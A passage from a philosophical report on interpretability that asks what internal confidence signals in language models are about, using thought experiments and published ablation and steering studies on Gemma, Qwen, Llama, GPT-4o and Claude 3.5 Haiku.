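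We can test this reading with a case in which one of the two contents is true and the other is false. Suppose pressing a lever always yields 0.7 ml of juice, but a monkey that is still learning estimates 0.5 ml. When the juice arrives, the prediction error is +0.2 ml. The content *this is 0.2 ml more than the lever usually gives* would be false, because the lever always gives the same amount, while *the estimate is 0.2 ml too low* would be true. With a learning rate of 0.1, the signal raises the estimate to 0.52 ml, and further presses bring it closer to 0.7 ml. This is what learning requires, so it would be odd to count the signal as a misrepresentation.

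A defender of the reward reading could fall back on the content *this is 0.2 ml more than 0.5 ml*, which is true. The signal supplies only the 0.2, and the 0.5 comes from the stored estimate, which seems to support Shea. But the estimate might only provide a starting point, as the speaker's location does in "The church is two miles north", which is about the church even though its truth depends on where the speaker is standing.

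How the brain uses the signal gives some reason to prefer Shea's reading. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply a theory on which a signal's content depends on the functions of the mechanisms that send and receive it. The mechanism that receives a prediction error revises a prediction. On their view, these revisions make later predictions more accurate, and only the signal's correspondence to how wrong the earlier prediction was can explain why. I find this persuasive but not conclusive, because the revisions would work just as well if the signal were about how far the reward was from a starting point that the estimate supplied.

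There is also some doubt about what the dopamine neurons signal. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman point to evidence that they also respond to errors in sensory predictions unrelated to reward. If so, reading the signal as only about reward is too narrow, while reading it as *the prediction was wrong* covers both kinds of error. Fry, Russell and colleagues report in *Devaluing memories of reward* that recent findings have led researchers to question whether prediction error fully accounts for what dopamine does.

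Even if the neurons signal reward prediction errors, Schultz's recordings don't isolate the effect of the stored estimate. The experimenters changed what the monkey expected by presenting or omitting the cue, so its expectation and its sensory input changed together. A more direct experiment would alter the estimate while keeping the cue and the juice the same, to see whether the neurons' response changed by the right amount.

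## What does it show when a state is altered and the signal does not follow?

Schultz's experimenters changed what a monkey expected by changing what it saw. A researcher who studies a language model can change its internal state without changing its input. For example, she can ask the model for the capital of Australia and, once the answer state has formed, weaken it so that Canberra is barely ahead of Sydney. The question and the correct answer stay the same. She then checks whether the signal has moved from 0.9, its value before she weakened the state.

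Suppose the answer state is weakened and the signal stays at 0.9. The signal is wrong if its content is *my answer state is strong*, but right if its content is *this question is familiar*, since the question is as familiar as before. In the second case, the signal would be wrong if it fell.

| After the researcher weakens the answer state | Signal judged as about the answer state | Signal judged as about the question |
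|---|---|---|
| Signal falls to match (it follows) | right | wrong |
| Signal stays at 0.9 (it does not follow) | wrong | right |

Whether or not the signal changes when the state is altered, it could be about the state or about something else. If a researcher alters the state, sees the signal stay at 0.9, and concludes that the model has misrepresented its own state, she has assumed that the signal is about the state, which her experiment didn't show. This analysis and the invented cases below are original to this report, though several papers discuss parts of the problem.

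A signal also has to change in the right way to count as following. Harding discusses a model that has to choose the verb after "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model had been using that information, we would expect the probabilities to move to 50% each. A move to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would show that the removal affected the model, but not in the expected way. A confidence signal that drops to 0.3 on every question after an ablation also hasn't followed the answer state. The researcher needs to say in advance what value would match.

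### Setting the state by a coin toss

The test is still useful, because it can show what a signal depends on when ordinary data can't. Suppose every question is either familiar or unfamiliar, and every answer state is either strong or weak. On 95% of ordinary questions, the familiar ones produce strong states and the unfamiliar ones produce weak states. One signal reads the answer state and another reads the question's familiarity, each with 90% accuracy.

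The second signal will usually match the answer state too. If it reads the input with reliability $r$, and the input and the state agree on a proportion $a$ of trials, it matches the state with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

The signal matches the state on $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ of trials. The second term covers trials on which the input disagrees with the state and the signal gets the input wrong, and so matches the state by accident.

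Now the researcher tosses a coin before each trial to decide whether to make the answer state strong or weak. The state and the input then agree only half the time, and the formula gives 0.5 however well the signal tracks the input.

| | Ordinary questions | State set by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that reads the state: matches the state | 90% | 90% |
| Signal that reads the state: matches the input | 86% | 50% |
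| Signal that reads the input: matches the state | 86% | 50% |
| Signal that reads the input: matches the input | 90% | 90% |

On ordinary questions, a researcher who records only how often each signal matches the state has to distinguish 90% from 86%. With 100 questions, chance alone typically moves each figure by about three points. After the coin tosses, the gap is much larger, 90% against 50%.

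She could instead have collected thousands of ordinary questions and looked only at the 5% on which state and input disagree. The first signal would match the state on 90% of these and the second on 10%. But such questions are likely to be odd in other ways. For example, they may have rare wording that a signal might respond to. The coin spreads the odd questions evenly between strong and weak states.

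If a signal matches the state more often than chance but not always, the researcher should also record how often it matches the input. Suppose a signal matches the state on 70% of the coin-toss trials. It might track the state on every trial with 70% reliability, or it might track the state on half the trials and the input on the other half, with 90% reliability each time. In the first case it would match the input on 50% of trials, and in the second on 70%.

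### Following a state without being about it

Suppose the signal passes, matching the answer state on 90% of the coin-toss trials. It then depends on the state and not on the familiarity of the question, but it could still be about Australia rather than about the state.

If a woman gets her football results from a newspaper and a misprint turns a 2–1 win into a 1–2 defeat, she will believe that her team lost. Her belief depends on what the newspaper prints, but it is about the match, and it is false. Similarly, a signal with the content *Canberra is the capital* would naturally depend on the answer state, since that is where the model holds its information about the capital. When a researcher weakens the state, the signal falls and becomes less accurate about Australia, where nothing has changed. So a signal that follows the state might be correctly representing the state or misrepresenting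 the world.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that shows this. Given two shapes and two faces, the task is to decide whether both pairs match or neither does. The intermediate variable $B_1$ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and $B_2$ does the same for the faces. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value.

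Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling. Without intervention, the circuit sets $B_1$ and $B_2$ to 1 and correctly outputs 1. Geiger and his co-authors consider an intervention that sets $B_2$ to 0. They say that $B_2$ then has the incorrect value, and that the output is incorrect as a result. On their account, this is one way to show that $B_2$ can misrepresent the faces and so meets the last of Harding's criteria for representation.

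Setting $B_2$ to 0 changes $C$ to 0. This output is wrong if $C$ is about the shapes and faces, because both pairs match, but right if $C$ is about whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree, because they don't. Geiger and colleagues take $C$ to answer the question about the pictures, which is reasonable because that is the task. But this is an assumption about what the circuit is for, since the intervention has the same effect on either reading.

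They also point out a difficulty with errors that a network makes without any intervention. Suppose a trained network behaves almost exactly like the circuit, but treats one particular pair of different faces as a match. We would like to say that it has misrepresented those faces. But the disjunction problem returns, because a second circuit with the exception built in would describe the network perfectly, and by that circuit's standard the network made no error. To count the exception as an error, we have to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the exception when it occurs. An intervention partly avoids this problem, because the researcher can also run the network without it and see what value $B_2$ would have had, but she still has to know that $B_2$ is about the faces.

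### A detector that measures length

A signal may produce accurate sentences about a model's states without being about those states in the way the sentences suggest. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that makes a model output "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (length) of an activation vector exceeds some threshold. Injecting a concept often makes the vector longer, so the rule could detect most injections with few false alarms.

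Suppose a model reports an alteration whenever the length of its activation vector exceeds 8, and the vector is normally (3, 4), which has length 5. If an experimenter adds (3, 4), the result is (6, 8), with length 10, and the model correctly reports an alteration. If she instead adds (−6, −8), a change twice as large, the result is (−3, −4). The vector's direction has reversed, but its length is still 5, so the model reports nothing. And if an unusual question produces (0, 9) without any interference, the model wrongly reports an alteration.

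The detector is wrong in the last two cases if its signal is a claim about alterations, but right in all of them if the signal is a measure of length. Length is a property of an internal state, so even as a measure of length the detector might count as higher-order in a narrow sense. But Singh and colleagues doubt that we need to say it represents anything. They compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. We can explain the bending by how the metals expand, and calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

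They suggest three properties that would count in favour of a state's being about the model's own processing, though none would settle the matter:

- It generalises in a way that suits its supposed content. A state that means *my processing is abnormal* should respond to many kinds of abnormality. A state that means something about one layer can properly be narrower.
- Later processing uses it as information about the model's processing, for example to decide how much to hedge.
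- Its supposed content can come apart from the cue that triggers it. For the length detector, the relevant cases are a long vector without an alteration, and an alteration without a long vector.

In the (−6, −8) case, a small example of this section's test, the researcher altered a state and the signal did not follow. Whether the signal was wrong depends on whether it was about alterations or about length, and there is little reason to think that a detector built only to respond to length is about alterations.

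### A needle that stays at half

A signal can fail to follow a change in a state for many reasons. Suppose someone siphons the petrol out of a car's tank and the reported fuel level stays at half. Most of us would guess that the wire from the tank has broken and the gauge is wrong about the fuel. But a second tank may have refilled the first. The car may be upside down, so the float that measures the fuel doesn't work. The dashboard may show the level recorded at the last stop. The needle may have dropped while a passenger reading it aloud kept repeating the old figure. Or the needle may be painted on, as in a toy car.

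All of these have counterparts in a neural network. It makes sense to check first whether the experiment altered the state, because if the state is still there, an unchanged signal is no evidence of error.

### Whether the state was really gone

Networks often compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and might be expected to encourage spare capacity. If a later layer rebuilds the Canberra state and the signal depends on the rebuilt state, then a signal of 0.9 is accurate, and it didn't follow the alteration because the state it depends on hardly changed.

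An obvious check is whether the model still answers "Canberra". If it does, with about the same probability, the answer state has survived somewhere. But a backup might feed the signal without doing much for the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to look for backups that do nothing until something else fails. The researcher removes a candidate component $u$ from the intact model and measures the effect. Then she removes the main components $S$, removes $u$ as well, and measures the extra effect. The score is the difference:

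$$\text{comp}_u(S) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - E(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

$z$ stands for the model's scores for possible next tokens, the subscript shows what she has removed (0 means nothing), and $E$ measures the size of a change. Suppose removing a component from the intact model has an effect of 0.1, and removing it once the main components are gone has an effect of 2.0. Its score is 1.9, which suggests a backup. A component that always matters might have an effect of 2.0 both times, and one that never matters 0.1 both times, so both score zero. To test a confidence signal, she could measure the effect on the signal instead of on the next token, then ablate the answer state together with any backups she finds.

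The size of the change also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablations as points on a scale and argues that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to a change in its input. The size of the change depends on the data. If a researcher replaces a state's strength with the average, say 0.6, the change is large on a question where the strength was 0.95 and almost zero where it was 0.62. If the signal doesn't change in the second case, she learns nothing. She can instead remove a quarter of the state, then half, then all of it, and check whether the signal responds at any point and whether some other component responds more as she removes more.

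She may also have changed something other than the state. Suppose a pattern consists of two numbers, 2 and 1, and her probe adds them to get 3, while the later layers use only the first number. If she changes the second number to −2, the probe's result falls to 0 and she concludes that she has removed the state, but the later layers' computation is unchanged. Harding warns about such false negatives, in which an intervention has no effect because it misses the form of the information that the rest of the network uses. Harding's remedy is to train several successful probes and require that the intervention change what all of them read. She also requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results as before. Otherwise the researcher may get a false positive because the intervention damaged other information, such as which country the question mentions.

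### Whether the network was in a normal condition

A signal that doesn't follow an altered state may still track that state under normal conditions, just as a gauge that fails upside down may work upright. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often put networks into states they would never reach on their own.

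Their simplest example again uses activations made of two numbers. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs all lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. A researcher who combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gets (1, 1). Both numbers come from natural activations, but the combination is about 1.41 from the centre and so falls outside the circle. They prove a more general version for most shapes the natural activations might form. They also tested three common methods of intervention on real networks, including one that adds the average difference between two kinds of input, and found that all three produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

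Some of these differences are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's result is the same. Other differences activate pathways that are normally inactive. This could stop a signal from following a change that it would have followed if the change had occurred naturally. It could also make a signal appear to follow when the ordinary mechanism played no part, so a positive result needs the same care. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a difference is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

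The usual precaution is to copy in a state from another question, so that its value is one the model produces naturally. She might take a weak answer state from a question on which the model gives similar probabilities to two cities. The circle example shows that this isn't always enough, because a state that occurs naturally in one context may be unnatural in another. So she should also measure how far the altered activations are from ordinary ones, and try a change of the same size in a random direction. If the random change also stops the signal from responding, or disrupts it just as much, she has learned little about the answer state.

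### Whether the signal uses an earlier copy

A signal can't follow a change made to a state after the state has already passed on the information the signal depends on. Suppose the answer state at the last word of the answer passes information to the next token at layers 15 to 18, and the signal at that token depends on this information. If the researcher weakens the answer state at layer 20, the signal will stay at 0.9. This could happen in practice, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B stores a confidence signal right after the answer.

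When a state is altered and the signal does not follow, whether the signal is wrong depends on the time it is about. It is false if it means *my answer state is strong now*, but true if it means *my answer state was strong when I produced the answer*. A true signal about the earlier state can still be a poor guide to the current one, like a note of the fuel level made before someone siphoned the tank.

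The researcher can test for a copy by making the same change at each layer in turn. If the signal follows changes before layer 15 but not changes after layer 18, it uses information collected between those layers. She can then change only the copy. If the signal follows that change, the copy links the original state to the signal.

It is harder to establish whether the signal is about the state's past strength or its present strength. For a confidence signal, there is some reason to favour the past. Once the model has output "Canberra", whether to trust that answer depends on how strong the state was when it produced the word, and changing the state later doesn't make the answer less likely to be correct. If the model instead used the signal to decide whether it could give the same answer again, the present strength would matter.

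### Whether only the report stayed the same

Sometimes the internal signal follows the altered state but the model's report doesn't. The signal might drop from 0.9 to 0.83 while the model still outputs "90%", because it nearly always outputs round numbers. Or the model may have learned to express high confidence whenever it gives a short factual answer. In both cases, a researcher who reads only the output will conclude that the signal didn't follow.

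To check whether an internal signal follows a change in the state, a researcher has to measure the signal separately. A probe helps but isn't enough. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found positions where a probe could predict the model's verdict on its own answer, but restoring the activations did not repair that verdict. So the researcher should also change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes.

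If the internal signal followed the change but the verbal report did not, we need to judge them separately. The sentence "I am 90% sure" has a meaning in English, and it may now be false even though the internal signal may be accurate about the answer state. Saying only that the model misrepresented its state would be misleading, since one part of the model was right and the error arose on the way to the output.

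### Never about the state, or wrong about it

Suppose the researcher has run all these checks and found that the answer state is much weaker, there is no backup, the activations are within their normal range, and the change came early enough, yet the internal signal is still at 0.9. Two explanations remain, the painted needle and the broken wire.

A researcher can also run the reverse experiment, holding the answer state fixed while changing the question. If the signal falls when the question has unfamiliar wording, even though the answer state is still strong, the signal tracks the wording. This favours the view that it was never about the state, but it isn't decisive, because a gauge with a broken wire may also respond to something it isn't meant to measure, such as engine heat.

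Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all, for example when a pattern of activations carries no information about it. To test for misrepresentation, she proposes correcting the activations, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the output improves as expected.

Her account concerns properties of the input, but we can adapt it to a model's own states. Suppose a model can answer from memory or look the answer up for a small penalty. With its answer states intact, it is right 90% of the time and rarely needs to look anything up. After a researcher weakens those states, it is right 40% of the time, but the signal stays high and the model still rarely looks anything up. The researcher then lowers the signal to match the weakened states. If the model now looks up most answers and does better, the high signal was misleading it.

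That is good evidence that the signal was wrong about something, but it might have been wrong about the answers rather than the answer states. An answer from a weak state is more likely to be false, so a signal meaning *this answer is correct* would also have been too high, and lowering it would also have helped.

### Evidence that the signal is wrong about the state

We can't determine what the signal is about from the mismatch, so we need other evidence. Three kinds seem most relevant, and the argument for each is this reference's own unless a source is cited.

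A signal that does not follow a state may still be about that state, like a fuel gauge with a broken wire, or it may have nothing to do with it, like a needle painted on the dashboard. Evidence that the signal used to follow the state favors the broken wire. So does finding that it follows changes in the answer state on most prompts, and stops only when the prompt has an unusual format or the researcher has ablated the layer that connects the two. If nobody can find conditions in which the signal follows the state, the painted needle is more likely. A fuel gauge that the factory forgot to connect would still be about the fuel, because its designer intended it to be, but nobody designed the internal signals of a language model. If a signal has a function, training gave it that function, and training could hardly have done so unless the signal and the state were connected at some point. The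 connection might have existed early in training and disappeared later, so a researcher with access to earlier versions of the model could look for it there.

A past connection is not sufficient, because the football fan's belief also depended on the newspaper. We also need to know what corrects the signal. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 20 times and answers "Sydney" 19 times. One developer trains models to give a confidence that matches whether the answer is true, which pushes the signal towards 0 on this question. Another trains them to give a confidence that matches how often they would repeat the answer, which pushes it towards 0.95. The two kinds of training would have similar effects on most questions, because answers a model gives consistently are usually true. But if a signal's content depends on its function, a signal that stays high after an ablation is wrong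 about the state only in the second developer's model, because the first developer's signal was trained to be right about capitals.

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that a system's ability to detect its errors is evidence of what its representations mean. But they note that a simple feedback mechanism can adjust a system without being sensitive to the content of anything in it. They think there is a better case for such sensitivity when a system monitors its accuracy by checking several sources of feedback against one another. In a language model, the developer's training algorithm makes the corrections, and the model may have no means of detecting the errors itself. Whether this matters depends on what representation requires, and the condition defended earlier requires only that states of the type can be false.

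The remaining kind of evidence is what the system does when the signal is false. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. She waits because she has a false belief about the bus, not because she is irrational. We can extend the example by supposing that the bus is running and Alice remembers the time correctly, but wrongly believes that her memory is unreliable. She would probably check the timetable on her phone before leaving home. A false belief about the bus and a false belief about her memory of the bus lead to different mistakes.

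A researcher can leave a model's strong Canberra state alone and force the signal down to 0.1. If the signal is about Australia, the model should act as if Canberra might not be the capital. It might hesitate to address a letter to an embassy there, or give Sydney more weight in later reasoning. If the signal is about the answer state, the model should act as if its recall were poor, for instance by answering the question again and comparing the results.

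People who doubt that Canberra is the capital also check, so checking doesn't distinguish doubt about the capital from doubt about one's own recall very well. A better test would give the model outside evidence that settles which city is the capital but not whether the model can recall it. Suppose the researcher holds the signal at 0.1 and adds a page from an atlas that names Canberra as the capital. She then offers the model two bets. One pays out if Canberra is the capital, and the other pays out if the model answers "Canberra" when asked again without the atlas.

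If the signal is about the answer state, the model should take the first bet, because the atlas supports it, and refuse the second, because a low signal means its recall is weak. Refusing would be a mistake, since its recall is in fact strong, and the obvious explanation would be that the signal is wrong about the state. If the signal is about Australia, holding it down should make the model hesitate over the first bet despite the atlas. It would affect the second bet much less, because that bet depends on what the model would answer, not on whether the answer is true.

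A real model might instead refuse both bets, and also refuse to bet that seven plus five is twelve. Forcing the signal down would then seem to have made the model more cautious in general, and there would be little reason to think the signal was about Canberra or the model's recall of it.

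## What happened when researchers altered the states behind a model's confidence?

In 2010, well before large language models existed, the psychologists Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans simulated a pair of neural networks in which the second bet on the performance of the first. They then degraded the first to see how the second responded. Because the second network was built to bet on the first, it was fairly clear what its bets were about. Nobody assigns such a purpose to the signals inside a language model, so researchers who alter the states behind a model's confidence have to work out from the results what the confidence is about.

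### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know when Gemma 3 27B computes the confidence it states. It might do so only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might compute confidence while answering, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

The researchers first had the model answer trivia questions, and 77.4% of its answers were correct. In a new prompt, they showed the model each question with its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%.

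To make a steering pattern, the researchers took the difference between the model's average activations for its 25 most confident answers and for its 25 least confident answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern couldn't just reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers then added or subtracted the pattern at one token and one layer at a time, at 6% or 15% of the usual size of the activations.

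| Where they steered | Effect on stated confidence | Layers with the largest effect (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | none | |
| First token of the answer | none | |
| Last token of the answer | moved it | |
| Line break after the answer | moved it | 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | none | |
| Colon just before the rating | moved it | 30–35 |

The effect at the line break is evidence that the model stores a confidence signal there before any request for a rating. Two other interventions support this. In one, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average, and confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. In the other, they copied line-break activations from one question to another. The model's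 confidence fell when the activations came from a question it was less confident about, and rose when they came from one it was more confident about. Swaps between questions with equal confidence had much less effect, so the line break doesn't hold only the content of the answer.

The researchers traced how information reaches the rating by preventing some tokens from attending to others. With a short prompt, stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, mainly in layers 22 to 28. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and the answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. The information therefore seems to go from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

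Ablation gave a different result in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Restoring or swapping its line-break activations changed its confidence, but replacing them with an average had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the model's reasoning text, especially at the end, so the model could use that text instead when rating its confidence. Ablation alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the line break was irrelevant.

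### An evaluation of the answer, or of two pieces of text?

The model produces the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer. If stated confidence were a direct readout of the signals that produce the answer, changing the activations at the colon should change it. Steering, patching and averaging the activations there did not change it. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

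Kumaran and colleagues take these results to support their second-order account, in which the model evaluates its answer in a partly separate step. They describe this step as an evaluation of "question-answer fit", which suggests a rival reading of what the signal is about. A teacher marking geography tests can judge that "Canberra" fits a question without thinking about any pupil's state of mind. The signal at the line break might likewise be about the text of the question and answer, which would make it a first-order state.

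The experiment's design gives some support to this reading. A language model's activations at a token depend only on the tokens up to that point, so, as the researchers note, the activations at the line break are the same whether the model has just generated "Canberra" or the prompt supplies it. They would also have been the same if the researchers had supplied an identically worded answer from another model.

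The signal could still be about the model's own answer state. The model forms a preference for "Canberra" each time it reads the question, even if the answer is already there, and the line break could draw on that preference. The null result at the colon is evidence that it mostly doesn't, but this evidence is incomplete. The strength of the answer may also be represented at the answer's own tokens, and steering at the last of these did change confidence. The steering pattern also came from comparing confident with unconfident answers, so applying it isn't the same as making "Canberra" less likely. The results cover changes in confidence, so they don't show how much the interventions weakened the preference for the answer.

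If the researchers did weaken the model's preference, its unchanged confidence was wrong about the preference but right about the fit between question and answer. Interpreting confidence as being about the fit explains more of the results. Confidence collapsed when the researchers removed the answer's tokens, and shifted when they cut the line break off from those tokens. Nobody has yet found conditions in which altering the colon changes confidence in this kind of task.

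### Swapping in the true answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions and then asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. For each question a model got wrong, they kept the question the same but edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given the correct answer, then asked for its confidence again.

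Their measure uses the model's scores for possible next tokens, before it outputs a number:

$$T = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the score for the first token of the number $c$. $H$ contains the high numbers 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains the low numbers 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A fall in $T$ means the model leans less towards high confidence. Changes in $T$ correlated with changes in the model's stated number (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

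Substituting the true answer sometimes raised confidence, sometimes lowered it, and sometimes made little difference. Zhao and colleagues concentrated on the questions where it sharply lowered confidence. The drop in that group is unsurprising, since they chose the questions for it, so they also tried other substitutes, using Qwen and one set of questions. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

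| Answer in the edited conversation | Average change in $T$ | Lower confidence judged as about Feilden | Lower confidence judged as about the model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Politician" (true) | −8.50 | wrong | right |
| "Political leader" (true, other words) | −8.24 | wrong | right |
| "Priest" (false but plausible) | −7.71 | right | right |
| "Board game" (unrelated, similar length) | −8.68 | right | right |

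The averages cover many questions, and the last two columns apply them to Feilden, assuming the model still favours "architect". The scores are logarithmic, so a fall of 8.5 makes the odds of a typical high number against a typical low one about 5,000 times smaller. A false answer had nearly the same effect as the true one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in "what it said, not in what is true".

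Every substitute appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. If the confidence signal were about what the model appears to have said, confidence in "priest" should have stayed high, but it did not. "Architect" differs from the other answers because the model itself produces it when asked. The results therefore fit the view that confidence depends on whether the written answer is the one the model favours. On that view, the high confidence in "architect" was accurate about the model's preference, although the answer was false.

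Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were chosen. The model was unusually confident in its own answers to them, so almost any replacement might have lowered its confidence. The finding also doesn't cover the questions where the truth raised confidence. When the researchers traced the parts of the network behind those increases, none of the ten most important were among the ten most important for the decreases. Confidence may be more sensitive to truth on those questions, but the substitution test on the first group can't show whether it is.

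The high confidence in "architect" was an error about the answer state if "architect" was barely ahead of "politician" inside the model. Zhao and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind. They found that the parts of the network that write confidence have little in common with the parts that recall facts, where earlier work had mainly located a model's real uncertainty. But a signal can be about a state in another part of the system, as a fuel gauge is about the tank, so this separation doesn't show that the confidence is wrong. Showing that would require comparing confidence with uncertainty question by question. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to such evidence when they found a weak relation between stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but the relation would also be weak if stated confidence were about something else.

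Zhao and colleagues also altered the parts that write confidence. In Qwen these were mostly feed-forward steps in layers 24 to 35 of 36, acting at the last token of the prompt. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 also mattered. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of 527,743 in Qwen and 693,267 in Llama, eliminated 74% to 79% of $T$. These parts are probably the output end of a route like the one in Gemma, where the final colon retrieves what the line break has stored.

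Weakening these parts made stated confidence match accuracy much better. On one set of questions, Llama's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when the researchers overwrote the ten most important parts with averages taken from the edited conversations. But a model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't respond to anything. For example, a model that gets one answer in five right and always states 20% has a calibration error of zero.

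The Brier score is a better check than calibration error because it also penalises a model that fails to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. After the overwriting it was 0.161, where lower is better. A gentler change, which subtracted half of the typical overconfidence pattern, left a larger calibration error of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. This suggests that overwriting the parts also removed some useful information. The results fit the researchers' suggestion that these parts push confidence up by default, whatever the question. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is wrong about people's weight only because the rest of the reading responds to weight. Similarly, this push is an error about the answer state only if the rest of the signal is about that state.

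### What confidence is used for

A signal's effects on behaviour can also be evidence of what it is about. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

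GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as the effect of a question's difficulty or of its wording and topic. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They derived the steering pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where its preference was slight. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

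The push towards high confidence made the model bolder without making it better informed. From the reported rates, one can calculate how many of all the questions it got right and wrong:

| | Answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 33.5% | 59.2% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 93.0% | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

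The model acted as if its answers were more reliable when they weren't, as one would expect if the signal were wrong about something. But neither abstaining nor checking an answer shows whether the model doubts the answer or its own recall.

It is also unclear whether the researchers altered confidence itself. They report that 67% of the steering effect came from moving probability between the abstain option and the real answers. But the model always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was most probable. A shift in those probabilities is therefore almost the same as the decision, and it would have occurred even if the pattern had only meant *abstain less*. Better evidence that the decision draws on confidence is that the models' confidence in the first round, when they could not abstain, predicted what they did in the second.

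Gemma's confidence was only weakly related to whether its answers were correct. On the measure used for the trivia answers, where 0.5 is chance, its rescaled confidence scored 0.62 and probes on its activations just before the answer scored at most 0.59. After controlling for the model's confidence, the researchers found no further information about correctness in those activations that helped predict abstention (0.51). GPT-4o's confidence tracked correctness much better, scoring 0.90.

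Gemma's low figure shows that it abstained on the basis of something other than reliable access to whether it was right. Its signal could still be about correctness, as GPT-4o's could, just as a poor thermometer's reading is still about temperature. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain if the chance that their answer was correct fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o's abstentions depended on both the threshold and its confidence, but not in the way the instruction described. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

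In all four models, the confidence that the model stated in words also predicted abstention, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the chosen option. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than that probability did, and the two measures were only loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activations just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the rescaled probability.

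That seems to conflict with the line-break experiments, where the position just before the answer had almost no influence on stated confidence. The format of the questions may explain the difference. In the multiple-choice task, all four answers were in the prompt, so the model could judge how well each one suited the question before choosing, whereas in the trivia task it had no answer to judge until it had written one. Probes found almost no information about either kind of confidence at the end of the multiple-choice question, before the options appeared. These results fit a signal about how well an answer suits a question, but they also fit a signal about the answer state, if that state only forms once the options are there.

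### A familiar name and an invented answer

Models also have internal signals that seem to indicate whether they know about a person or thing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes one such mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the paper, the model declines to answer by default, but a name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch that default off. The reviewer adds that a name such as Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, may be familiar enough to do the same even when the model lacks the facts, and the model then makes something up.

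The feature could mean *I know about this* or *this name is familiar*, and either would explain what happens. On the first reading, the feature was wrong about Karpathy. On the second, it was right, and the model's mistake was to answer because the name was familiar.

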